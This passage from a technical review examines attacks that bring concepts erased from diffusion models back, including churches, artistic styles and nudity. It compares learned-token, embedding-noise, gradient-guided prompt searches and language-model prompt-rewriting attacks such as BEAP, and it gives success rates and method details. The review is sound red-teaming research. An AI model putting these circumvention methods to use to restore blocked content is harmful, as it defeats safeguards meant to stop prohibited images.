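Kim and colleagues also measured how the attack's success depends on the bound and the number of steps. The table gives attack success rates in percent for their harmless concepts, with the rate for ordinary prompts on ESD models for comparison.

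| Concept | ESD, no attack | Attack steps | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.1 | Bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4 | 10 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Van Gogh | 4 | 20 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Church | 16 | 10 | 70 | 86 | 90 |
| Church | 16 | 20 | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| Parachute | 6 | 10 | 60 | 68 | 88 |
| Parachute | 6 | 20 | 56 | 76 | 90 |
| Golf ball | 4 | 20 | 32 | 56 | 74 |

Kim and colleagues do not state which models they attacked. They label the rows "RACE-Church" and so on, which elsewhere in their paper means a model trained with their defence. But they use the results to choose the attack's settings for training, and they treat a higher success rate as better, so the targets were more likely ESD models before the defence was applied. If the labels are literal, the defence fails badly against the same kind of noise it was trained on, since the attack would still recover a church 86% of the time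 at a bound of 0.1 and ten steps.

(The table omits golf ball at ten steps. The published values there are identical to those for church at 20 steps, and much higher than golf ball's own values at 20 steps, so they are probably a copying error.)

A larger bound raises the attack rate considerably for the three objects but hardly at all for Van Gogh's style, where the smallest bound already gives 88%. Doubling the number of steps makes little difference, as expected if ten steps can already reach any permitted $d$. All the attack rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per concept. A gap of four points could then come from just two images, so small gaps in the table mean little.

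A search that uses one denoising step can bring an erased concept back, but not as well as a search that uses more. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches that used 100 samples, ten samples or one, where a sample is a combination of a denoising step and random noise. All three searches took ten optimisation steps. For church, the CLIP score between the resulting images and the concept was 25.23 with 100 samples, 24.32 with ten and 23.95 with one. For Van Gogh, the scores were 27.27, 27.24 and 24.77. The single-sample search follows RACE's approach, but Yin and colleagues optimised token embeddings and attacked models from which ESD had only partly erased the concept. The comparison therefore shows that using one sample weakens the attack, but not how much it would weaken an attack that adds noise to a whole encoding.

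### 768 numbers against 59,136

A learned token gives the attacker 768 numbers to adjust, and a full encoding gives 77 times as many. A learned token can still change much of the encoding. In "a photo of a [placeholder]", changing the placeholder's vector can alter the encoding at the placeholder's position and every later one, which is 72 of the 77 positions. But the attacker cannot adjust these 72 vectors separately, because they all depend on the same 768 numbers.

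Unbounded noise can reproduce the effect of any learned token in the same prompt, because the attacker can set $d$ to the difference between the encodings with and without the token. A learned token can't reproduce the effect of all noise, since most arrays of 59,136 numbers are not the encoding of any prompt, even one with a learned token. If the noise is bounded, it can't reproduce the effect of every learned token either, because a token may change some numbers in the encoding by more than $b$.

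The lowest possible loss with unbounded noise is therefore no higher than with a learned token, but a lower loss does not guarantee a better picture.

The loss measures how well the denoiser predicts noise in the examples used for the search. With many adjustable numbers, the search can fit peculiarities of those examples that do not help with new images. This risk is greatest with only one sample. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, so a single-step search adjusts more than three numbers in $d$ for every number the denoiser predicts.

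The larger space also contains many encodings unlike any the denoiser was trained on. In the encoding of "a photo of a church", the end marker and padding take up 71 of the 77 positions. *TRCE* (2025) reports that the vectors at these positions contribute most to the image and that, within one prompt, they all carry similar meaning. Because they are so similar, part of the TRCE erasure procedure uses only the first of them to save computation. Real encodings of short prompts thus vary in far fewer than 59,136 independent ways. Noise can push each of the 71 vectors in a different direction, and the denoiser's training doesn't ensure a sensible picture when that happens.

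The search may miss a successful encoding even when one exists. Beerens and colleagues attacked a model protected by AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder, so an encoding inserted after the text encoder goes to the original denoiser. The original encoder's output for "a painting in the style of van Gogh" must therefore be a successful encoding. Yet their searches restored Van Gogh's style in only about 92% of attempts, compared with 99.8% on an ESD model, where a successful encoding isn't guaranteed to exist.

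Published results do not show which attack recovers erased concepts more often. For churches erased with ESD, Pham and colleagues measured 87.4% with a learned token in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. The RACE table gives 86% for noise with a bound of 0.1 and ten steps, if its targets were ESD models, and Beerens and colleagues report up to 100% without a bound. But the erased models differed even before the attacks. Ordinary prompts produced a church in 0.8% of images for Pham and colleagues, 16% for RACE and 20.2% for Beerens and colleagues. The studies also used different prompts, and Beerens and colleagues used a different kind of classifier.

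### What the bound controls

Attacks on image classifiers usually bound the change to keep it invisible to people. That reason does not apply to prompt encodings, which nobody looks at. An attacker with white-box access can ignore the bound.

The bound also keeps $c + d$ fairly close to encodings that the denoiser can handle, which probably helps image quality. Experiments in *SafeText* (2025), a method that retrains the text encoder, support this indirectly. In them, changing only an embedding's direction or only its length was enough to alter the images from safe prompts, and a bound on $d$ limits both changes.

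Researchers can also use the bound to decide which encodings a defence should cover. Kim and colleagues chose a bound of 0.1 for training. A bound of 0.2 made the attack slightly stronger, but they expected that training with that bound could harm the model's image quality.

The limit $b$ applies to each number separately, so the encoding as a whole can change a lot even when $b$ is small. If all 59,136 numbers change by 0.1, the length of $d$ is $0.1 \times \sqrt{59{,}136}$, or about 24.3.

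Beerens and colleagues optimised the encoding without the bound. They optimised it either to make the erased model predict the true noise, as above, or to make its prediction match the original model's prediction for the concept's name. With the second objective, the success rate for Van Gogh's style rose from 3.4% to 99.8% under ESD, from 32.2% to 100% under Ablating Concepts and from 52.8% to 98.4% under UCE. Their classifier recognised the style in 99.4% of the original model's images, so by this measure the recovery was complete or nearly complete.

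Beerens and colleagues also started searches from many different encodings, some from the Van Gogh prompt padded with random characters and others from random characters alone. Wherever they started, they found a successful encoding nearby. Searches that began close to the Van Gogh prompt moved away from it, more so on the erased model than on the original. The toy case is similar, because the attacker gains nothing from the blocked first number and has to use the second. However, they judged closeness by the angle between encodings and by a two-dimensional map, and they plotted only successful searches. Their result does not show how small a bound on each number could be before the attack stops working.

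The attack did not defeat every erased model, even with free access to the encoding. Against ScissorHands, another method that changes the U-Net, its success rate was 64.6% for church, 18.0% for garbage truck and 4.8% for parachute, using the better objective in each case. These figures are hard to reconcile with Beerens and colleagues' conclusion that erased models "can always be recalled". However, they may partly reflect poor image quality, which ScissorHands damages far more than the other methods do. Noise in the encoding cannot repair that damage because it changes the denoiser's input but not its weights.

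## How do these attacks differ from attacks that search for words?

Learned token embeddings and sentence-level noise are both arrays of numbers, so the search for them can follow the gradient in any direction and stop at any point. A discrete prompt attack must produce text that somebody can type, so each position in the prompt must hold an entry from the tokeniser's vocabulary, and the search cannot end at a value between entries.

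### The size of the search

Apart from the start and end markers, CLIP's vocabulary has 49,406 tokens. An attacker can arrange five of them in $49{,}406^5$ ways, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Trying every string at a rate of a thousand per second would take more than nine trillion years. (The attacker can't type all of these, because the tokeniser splits some strings differently from the tokens that produced them.)

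Token vectors learned by gradient descent, as in Textual Inversion, may be far from every entry in the vocabulary, so replacing each one with the nearest entry to get words may change it considerably. The 49,406 entries leave almost all of the space empty, since the 768 numbers in a vector can have $2^{768}$ combinations of plus and minus signs, or about $10^{231}$.

The nearest vocabulary entry may also not be the one that best restores the concept. In the toy model, suppose the two numbers now describe a single token. After erasure, the concept's strength is 0.3 times the second number, and a search without limits finds the vector $(1, 3)$, with a strength of 0.9. If the vocabulary contains only $(1.5, 1)$ and $(-3, 2.5)$, rounding picks $(1.5, 1)$, which is about half as far away, and the strength drops to 0.3. The other entry would have given 0.75. Rounding picks the weaker entry because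 distance counts both numbers equally, while the erased model responds only to the second. With several learned tokens, rounding moves all of them, and the text encoder's layers then mix the errors.

Discrete attacks therefore need a way to score real strings during the search. The scoring method also determines how much access the attack needs.

### Matching the text encoder

The score that takes the least compute uses only the text encoder. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) searched for five characters that, when added to the end of a prompt, change its CLIP encoding as much as possible. It measured the change by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two encodings. The attack is called "query-free" because the search never runs the denoiser.

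Their best search method was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate strings and repeatedly alters the most promising ones. Across 20 prompts, it lowered the average CLIP score between the original prompt and the image from 0.277 to 0.203. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271.

In one example, the extra characters turned a bicycle against a brick wall into something like a robot, an effect that a person reading the string would not have guessed. The team suspected that the word "wall" and an added "E" had evoked the film *WALL-E*. But adding the film's name itself barely changed the CLIP score (0.291, against 0.293 with no addition), while the string from the search lowered it to 0.217.

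Zhuang and colleagues also targeted single parts of a picture, such as "a young man". They took ten sentences containing the phrase, encoded each with and without it, and subtracted the encodings. They then ran the search only on the coordinates where the difference had the same sign in all ten cases. This tended to remove the man and leave the rest of the scene. All these tests show that a few typed characters can move an encoding a long way, but they do not test erasure, because they used the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 and made content disappear.

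Ring-A-Bell uses a similar subtraction to put a concept in. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For churches, a pair might be "a village with a church" and "a village". Averaging the differences between their encodings gives a concept vector:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{+}) - f(P_i^{-})\big].$$

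Here $f$ is the text encoder, and $P_i^{+}$ and $P_i^{-}$ are the prompts with and without the concept. The attack adds this vector, at a chosen strength $\eta$, to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $P$. A genetic algorithm then looks for a string of $K$ tokens whose encoding comes as close as possible to the result:

$$\min_{\hat P \in S^K} \; \lVert f(\hat P) - \big(f(P) + \eta\,\hat c\big)\rVert^2,$$

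where $S$ is the vocabulary. The target is an ordinary encoding plus an array, much like $c + d$ in an attack with sentence-level noise. However, $\hat c$ comes from the text encoder alone, so the search gets no information about what the erasure missed.

Hsu and colleagues' new prompts raised the attack success rate on an ESD model with nudity erased from 12.63% to 35.79%. They also raised the original model's rate from 52.63% to 93.68%, which means much of the gain came from the prompts being more explicit. As a share of the original model's rate, the erased model's rate rose from 24% to 38%.

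Ring-A-Bell looks weaker on harmless objects. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from another study in which Ring-A-Bell recovered a church from an ESD model in 2% of cases, compared with 14% for ordinary prompts.

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) places MMA-Diffusion, from 2024, in the same family. MMA-Diffusion also searches the embedding space for prompts and needs the target model's text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a public CLIP encoder, but the operator of a closed service may not reveal which encoder it uses.

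### Using the denoiser

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, score a prompt by its effect on the erased model's denoiser. Their attack, P4D, runs the original and erased models side by side. The original model receives a prompt $P$ that names the concept, the erased model receives a candidate $P^*$, and both get the same noisy latent. The attack looks for a $P^*$ that makes the two noise estimates agree:

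$$\min_{P^*}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c(P)) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c(P^*))\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the original and erased weights. Beerens and colleagues used the same target for sentence-level noise. P4D differs in that $P^*$ must be text.

P4D searches for text by combining continuous and discrete optimisation. It keeps one vector per token, which can take any value. In each round it replaces every vector with its nearest vocabulary entry, runs the erased model on the result and computes the gradient there. It then applies this gradient to the unrounded vectors, a technique from PEZ, an earlier prompt-search method. Most updates are too small to change the text, but they add up until a vector is closer to a different entry and the token changes. Because the loss is always computed on real vocabulary entries, the result doesn't need a final rounding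 step that could make it worse.

The hybrid saves effort because running a denoiser takes a lot of computation. A score measures only how good one string is, while a gradient also indicates how to change all 768 numbers at every position, and so which of the 49,406 entries to try next. The extra information matters less when scoring takes little computation. When Hsu and colleagues replaced their genetic algorithm with PEZ, results were worse on every model for violence and mixed for nudity.

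Chin and colleagues tested their attack on ESD models that had each erased a harmless object, either a car or a French horn. They used only prompts that produced the object on the original model but not on the erased one, made three images per prompt, and counted a success if any of them showed the object. When the attack wrote 16-token strings from scratch, it recovered the car for 40.42% of the prompts and the French horn for 62.62%. When it inserted tokens into the original prompt instead, the rates were 34.87% for the car and 29.50% for the French horn.

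They also ran a version that never rounds, and it did worse than P4D in 11 of 14 comparisons. For the French horn, it reached 25.02%, against 62.62% for P4D with 16-token strings. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to be a handicap, even though free vectors can always reach a loss at least as low as text can, because every string of tokens is also a permitted list of vectors. The search without rounding probably drifted to vectors that fitted the noise predictions but made poor pictures. Rounding at each iteration keeps the search among vectors that the text encoder saw in training, which may help in the same way as the bound on sentence-level noise.

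P4D also beat a Textual Inversion baseline, by 50.65% to 11.91%, on a model from which ESD had erased nudity. However, Chin and colleagues learned the baseline's tokens on the original model, from three images each, and then moved them to the erased model. Concept Inversion learns its tokens on the erased model itself, so this result does not show that words work better than learned tokens.

UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, needs no second model. Instead, it uses an image that shows the concept and relies, as Kim and colleagues did, on a diffusion model's ability to classify images. Write $E(c)$ for the model's average squared error when it predicts noise in that image under prompt $c$. If all candidate prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $c'$ is the right label for the image $x$ is

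$$p(c' \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(c')}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{E(c')}\sum_{c_j \neq c'} e^{-E(c_j)}}.$$

The errors of the other prompts do not depend on $c'$, so the attacker can maximise this probability by minimising $E(c')$. (Zhang and colleagues derive the same objective less directly, through an inequality.) $E(c')$ is the Textual Inversion loss, so UnlearnDiffAtk solves the same problem as a learned-token attack, except that its answer must be text. It also updates token embeddings by gradient and projects them onto the vocabulary.

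For objects and styles, the attack puts three extra tokens in front of the original prompt. On ESD models, it raised the success rate from 14% to 60% for church and from 2% to 24% for garbage truck. P4D reached 56% and 20%. Attacking each object prompt took about 31 minutes on one workstation graphics card, compared with about 44 for P4D. The source of the target image made little difference. For church, images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked as well as images from version 1.4, the erased model's base.

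Random words achieve much of this effect. On an ESD model with nudity erased, plain prompts succeeded in 20.42% of cases, prompts with random added text in 57.75% (with a budget of 40 tries) and UnlearnDiffAtk in 76.05%. Random text thus achieved two-thirds of the attack's gain over plain prompts without any optimisation. When Chin and colleagues inserted random tokens into prompts for cars, the success rate was 22.71%, compared with 34.87% for optimised tokens. An attack's success rate therefore means little without a control that gets the same number of tries, although erasure that fails against random additions is still fragile.

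A longer string allows far more combinations but doesn't make the attack much stronger. When Zhang and colleagues tried lengths from three to nine tokens on the nudity model, the attack's success rate stayed between 71% and 76%.

### Letting a language model write the prompts

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk start from nothing for each new prompt and often end in gibberish. Two attacks from 2026 use language models instead.

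ReLAPSe, published in February, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to rewrite prompts. The model writes eight versions of a prompt, the erased denoiser scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a rewritten prompt $y$ is

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{t_k}, t_k, \varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{t_k}, t_k, c(y))\rVert^2\Big].$$

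This is how much better the erased model predicts the noise in a picture of the concept when given $y$ instead of the empty prompt, averaged over $K = 12$ denoising steps. ReLAPSe needs the denoiser's noise estimates but not its gradients. An ordinary image service does not return these estimates.

Kolton and colleagues trained the language model in two ways. The first method focuses on a single target image and stops as soon as a prompt works. It recovered a church from an ESD model in 96% of cases and a garbage truck in 82%. The second trains one language model on the whole set of target images, and the model can then produce prompts without a separate search for each. It recovered the church in 84% of cases and the garbage truck in 50%.

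ReLAPSe also succeeded where earlier discrete attacks had failed. On the model from which AdvUnlearn had erased churches, UnlearnDiffAtk had a success rate of only 8%, barely above the 6% for ordinary prompts. ReLAPSe reached 92% with training on single images and 100% with the shared language model, which shows that there were working typed prompts UnlearnDiffAtk had not found.

The margins over older attacks are less certain. Kolton and colleagues sampled several prompts for each case and counted a success if any of them worked, but their main comparisons don't include an untrained language model given the same number of attempts. In their printed parachute example, the rewritten prompt still contains the word "parachute" and mostly adds scenery. Perhaps a fluent description is often enough, and the reward adds less than the totals suggest. The baselines, which they took from other papers,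 are also inconsistent. P4D recovers a church from ESD in 56% of cases in one comparison and 20% in another. For Van Gogh's style on ESD, ReLAPSe reached 44%, while another attack, ZIUM, reached 86%.

BEAP, from May 2026, needs only the access that a customer of an image service has, which is the ability to submit prompts and see the resulting images. Komaei Koma and colleagues use a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to write ten versions of a prompt. They send these to the erased model and score each image on whether the concept is present, whether the image matches the original request, and how good it looks. The language model then uses the scores to write ten more versions, for up to ten rounds, so the attack uses at most 100 images per prompt.

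The language model also gets a list of common English words related to the concept. The team calculated a concept vector from pairs of prompts, as in Ring-A-Bell, and picked the words whose encodings point in the direction closest to that vector's. They used a separate public text encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the target uses.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attacked Receler, an erasure method that adds small trained components to the cross-attention layers. In their test with golf balls, ordinary prompts never produced one, Ring-A-Bell's prompts did in 8% of cases, and BEAP's did in 92%. BEAP still reached 86% without the word list, so most of its success comes from rewriting prompts in response to the scores. The team judged the final images with a different classifier from the one that guided the search, which reduces the risk that BEAP's prompts only fooled the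 first classifier.

For nudity, BEAP had an average success rate of 97.8% across five erasure methods, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and used about 32 images per prompt. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for only 50% of the benchmark's own prompts, so BEAP's prompts must also have been more explicit. When images also had to be of good quality and match the original request to count as successes, BEAP's average fell to 53.2% and UnlearnDiffAtk's to 18.8%.

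BEAP's prompts read much more like ordinary text than Ring-A-Bell's. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, averaged 569 for BEAP, 505 for the benchmark's original prompts and 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell. A gibberish detector flagged every Ring-A-Bell prompt and 26% of BEAP's. But it also flagged 51% of the original prompts, so an operator who relied on it would reject many prompts that nobody had optimised.

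### Are continuous attacks realistic?

Komaei Koma and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming an unrealistic attacker, who either has the model's weights or submits gibberish that a simple filter could catch. They are discussing typed prompts, but their point about weights applies even more to continuous attacks, because nobody can type the result as a prompt.

They are right about services that accept only text. If a learned token makes a model generate garbage trucks after that concept was erased, the operator still doesn't know whether any customer could do so by typing a prompt. BEAP is a much better test of such a service.

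The objection fails for a model with published weights, because the attacker already has everything a continuous attack requires and could even retrain the model. Chin and colleagues argue that a model should not produce prohibited content, no matter how unlikely a person is to type the prompt. That standard is sensible for weights that the developer cannot take back, though a service operator can also rely on filters and image checks.

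Continuous attacks are also a stricter test than word searches. Unbounded noise can reach any encoding, including that of every typed prompt, so if no such noise could bring a concept back, no typed prompt could either. The reverse does not hold, because a model may never produce the concept from typed text but still produce it from an encoding that matches no text. A failed attack with one learned token rules out less, because the token can stand in for any single vocabulary entry at its position, but not for every string of five entries.

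In practice, discrete searches seem especially prone to missing prompts that would work. In Saha and colleagues' tests on AdvUnlearn's model, UnlearnDiffAtk rarely recovered a garbage truck, while a learned token usually did. ReLAPSe later found typed prompts that recovered churches and parachutes from the same model in over 90% of cases, though UnlearnDiffAtk's result alone would have made the model look safe against typed prompts. The concepts differ, so the comparison is loose, but here the continuous attack better indicated what typed prompts could do.

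Discrete prompts have a clear practical advantage because an attacker can try the same text on any model. A token learned for Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not fit version 2.0, whose text encoder uses vectors of a different length (1,024 numbers). Chin and colleagues tested how well nudity prompts transfer between models. Of the 16-token prompts that worked on ESD, 94.90% also worked on SLD-Max, and 62.24% worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a negative prompt. But only 17.78% of the prompts found on SLD-Max worked on ESD.

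Zhang and colleagues reused their ESD prompts on models treated with Forget-Me-Not. The prompts succeeded 81.69% of the time on version 1.4 and 39.44% on version 2.0. Ordinary prompts already succeed on the version 1.4 model about 88% of the time, according to a baseline that Kolton and colleagues cite, so the 81.69% figure is not evidence of transfer.

| | Learned token embedding | Sentence-level noise | Discrete prompt |
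|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to find it | Weights and gradients of the text encoder and denoiser | Weights and gradients of the denoiser | Ranges from full weights (P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk) to returned images only (BEAP) |
| Access needed to use it | The token lookup table, or a service that accepts uploaded tokens | The denoiser's text input, or a service that accepts prompt encodings | A prompt box |
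| Search space | 768 continuous numbers per token | Up to 59,136 continuous numbers | About 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens |
| Visibility to a text filter | Only the placeholder's label | None, since the typed prompt stays the same | Full, though fluent text is harder to flag than gibberish |
| Transfer between models | Needs a compatible text encoder | Needs encodings of the same shape, and the search fits the noise to one denoiser | Works as input to any model, with widely varying success |
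| What a success proves | Someone with the weights can get the concept by adding one token | Some encoding makes the denoiser produce the concept, though perhaps no text does | Someone can get the concept by typing, if no filter or image checker intervenes |

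## Do the attacks find a concept that was left in the model, or put it there?

When a learned token makes an erased model draw a church, there are two possible explanations. The erasure may have left the model able to draw churches and only blocked certain inputs, in which case the search found an input that still worked. Or the erasure may have removed that ability, and the search restored it using the example photographs.

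Teaching is a real possibility, because that is what people normally use Textual Inversion for.

If the concept stayed in the model, a successful attack shows that the erasure failed, and a more thorough method might stop it. If the search supplied the concept, the attack would also work on a model whose developer had removed every church from the training data, and no erasure method could withstand it. Pham and colleagues pointed out in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* that if inversion could produce entirely new concepts, even filtering the training data might not prevent harmful images.

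Both explanations could be partly true. A search might take towers and arched windows from what remains in the model, and their arrangement from the photographs. The most useful comparison is therefore with a model that never learned the concept. The better an attack works on such a model, the less its success on an erased model counts as evidence that the concept was left there.

### How an edit can block one input

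The objective that UCE minimises shows how an edit could block an input and remove little else. Suppose the developer erases a single concept, whose name has the vector $c$, and replaces it with a substitute $c^*$. Let $B$ be the sum of $c_i c_i^T$ over all the vectors that UCE erases or preserves, and assume that $B$ has an inverse. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

$$W^{\text{new}} = W^{\text{old}} + W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,c^T B^{-1}.$$

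When the layer receives a vector $c'$, the edit adds $W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)$, multiplied by the number $c^T B^{-1} c'$, to the output. This number is close to 1 for the concept's own name, so the layer responds as if it had received the substitute. If the number is 0, the layer responds to $c'$ exactly as it did before the edit. The vectors that give 0 form a 767-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space.

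The edit therefore filters only one direction. The formula does not show whether any vectors the edit leaves unchanged can produce an image of a church, because that depends on the original model. Most other methods train the denoiser and have no such formula, so testing the input-blocking hypothesis for them requires experiments. Pham and colleagues left for future work the question of why such different techniques all seemed to behave like input filters.

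### Models that never learned the concept

Pham and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, they applied Textual Inversion to the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four film characters. To estimate how common each character was in the model's training data, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for the pictures most similar to it. They found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few pictures of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099, who first appeared in a film released after the collection. Textual Inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters than for the two common ones.

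The other experiment controlled the training data directly. The team trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using all ten digits for one model and leaving out the zeros for the other. Inversion produced worse zeros on the model trained without them.

These controls count against the most extreme version of the teaching explanation, in which a search can put any concept into any model. They do not show how much the example images contribute when an attack on an erased model succeeds. The team published the results as pictures without success rates, and "worse" could mean anything from slightly distorted to unrecognisable. The characters may also differ in how hard they are to draw. A zero is a simple loop, like parts of a six or a nine, so the model without zeros had still learned something useful for drawing one.

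Concept Inversion's success with churches would be easier to interpret if we could compare it with the same attack on a full-size model trained without churches, but such a model would be expensive to build.

The transfer of learned tokens from erased models to the original Stable Diffusion also does not show whether the attacks find a remaining concept or put it there. A token that produces a church by combining towers and windows would probably work in the original model too, because that model can also generate towers and windows.

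### The same attack on different erasures

Applying one attack to models with different kinds of erasure gives a partial substitute for the missing control. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, did this for seven erasure methods. They propose two accounts of what erasure does:

- In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it, but can still draw it.
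- In *destruction-based removal*, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any input. The prompt still pushes the image towards the concept, and the model ends up drawing something nearby.

Ordinary prompts cannot show whether a concept is still in the model. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a string of random letters, so a coherent picture without a church does not show that the model has forgotten churches.

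Two of the seven methods are new here. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise added to them. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each resulting model with several probes. They learned tokens from 100 images over 3,000 rounds, and ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for typeable text. In a "completion" probe, the original model carried out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. In another probe, they added random noise after every denoising step, made 24 images per prompt with different settings, and kept the one that CLIP scored closest to the concept. The table gives the percentage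 of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

| Method | Typed name | Learned token | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
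| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Learned tokens restored the concept in 71.2% of images from UCE models and 65.9% from ESD-x models, but in only 0.6% from models treated with gradient ascent. If 100 example images were enough to teach any model a concept, the last figure should have been much higher. General damage to the gradient ascent models cannot fully explain the difference, because they still drew unrelated concepts correctly about half the time.

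However, erasing churches with gradient ascent trains the model to make errors specifically on pictures of churches, which may leave it worse at them than a model that has never seen one. The comparison therefore shows that some erasures can stop a learned token, but not that a learned token would fail on a model that never learned the concept.

The extra-noise probe is better evidence that concepts stay in the model, since it uses no example images. The random noise contains no information about churches, and CLIP only chooses among pictures that the erased model has already made. Even so, the concept appeared in 30.7% of the selected images from ESD-x models, compared with 3.6% for ordinary prompts. Much of this does not even need the extra noise. With a standard sampler that adds a normal amount of randomness at each step, the rate for ESD-x was already 20.4%. For ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE,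 then, a good part of the ability to draw the concept was still there. (Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can bring a concept back, but it adds little, because it assumes that some trace of the concept remains.)

The completion probe is harder to interpret because the original model starts each picture. That start is not enough to produce the concept, which appeared in 42.7% of cases for UCE but only 1.1% for gradient ascent. But when the original model ran ten steps instead of five, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from the original model.

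Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a missing square that covered about 19% of a picture, in the middle. They ran their classifier on the whole picture, so it could often recognise the concept from the untouched part. Scores for the seven methods ranged only from 61.7% to 69.1%.

Finally, Lu and colleagues followed what each model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often settled on a consistent replacement, while the two ESD variants produced more varied pictures. This fits the distinction between removal and avoidance, although they caution that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. They don't regard the two categories as absolute. Task Vector, for example, resisted learned tokens but still recognisably filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

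### What a learned token is made of

If a search finds a concept that the model kept, the learned vector might reveal how the model kept it. A vector of 768 numbers means nothing to a human reader, so Chen and colleagues built theirs from the vectors of existing words. Their attack, SubAttack, which they first published in 2025, uses the sum

$$v_{\text{att}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = g_\Theta(v_i) \ge 0,$$

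where $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the token embeddings in CLIP's vocabulary. A small network $g_\Theta$ reads each embedding and outputs its weight $\alpha_i$. The search uses the same loss as Textual Inversion, but it adjusts the small network instead of the vector itself. The weights cannot be negative, because earlier work on language models had found that sums are easier to interpret when they only add concepts.

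After finding one token, SubAttack removes that token's direction from every vector in the vocabulary and searches again, until it has five tokens at right angles to one another. On ESD models with churches erased, SubAttack succeeded in 91.3% of cases and Concept Inversion in 82.0%. But SubAttack had an advantage, because a case counted as a success if any of its five tokens worked.

The words with the largest weights are clearly linked to the erased concept. For "church", they include activities that take place in a church, names from the Bible and the Scots word "kirk". For "Van Gogh", they include "oats" and "night". For "garbage truck", erased with ESD, they include "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill", although ordinary prompts produced a garbage truck only 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that erasure suppresses the obvious words and leaves the looser associations in place.

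The words show which material the search used, but they fit both explanations. "Landfill" may be linked to a complete concept of a garbage truck that is still in the model. Or the search may have combined the model's concepts of bins and landfills into a truck that resembles the examples. The tokens also worked in the original Stable Diffusion more than 80% of the time, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the associations came from there. But, as with Concept Inversion, a newly assembled concept would probably also work in the original model.

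The list of words is not unique either. The vocabulary has about 49,400 vectors in a space of only 768 dimensions, so many different sets of weights can produce the same token. The list also doesn't necessarily have a dominant word. In an example at the start of the paper, the largest weight is 0.08 and the next five range from 0.07 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues say that the directions they recover may not be the only ones, and that the model may not store the whole concept as a sum of this kind.

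They use these directions to build a defence, SubDefense. It collects the learned tokens as the columns of a matrix $V$ and removes their directions from every vector in the vocabulary:

$$v_i^{\text{def}} = v_i - V(V^T V)^{-1}V^T v_i.$$

The defence needs no retraining of the denoiser. On a UCE model with churches erased, removing 20 directions cut SubAttack's success rate from 82.7% to 5.2%, even though the attacker searched for new tokens after the defence was in place. RECE, which also strengthens UCE models, reduced it only to 80.3%.

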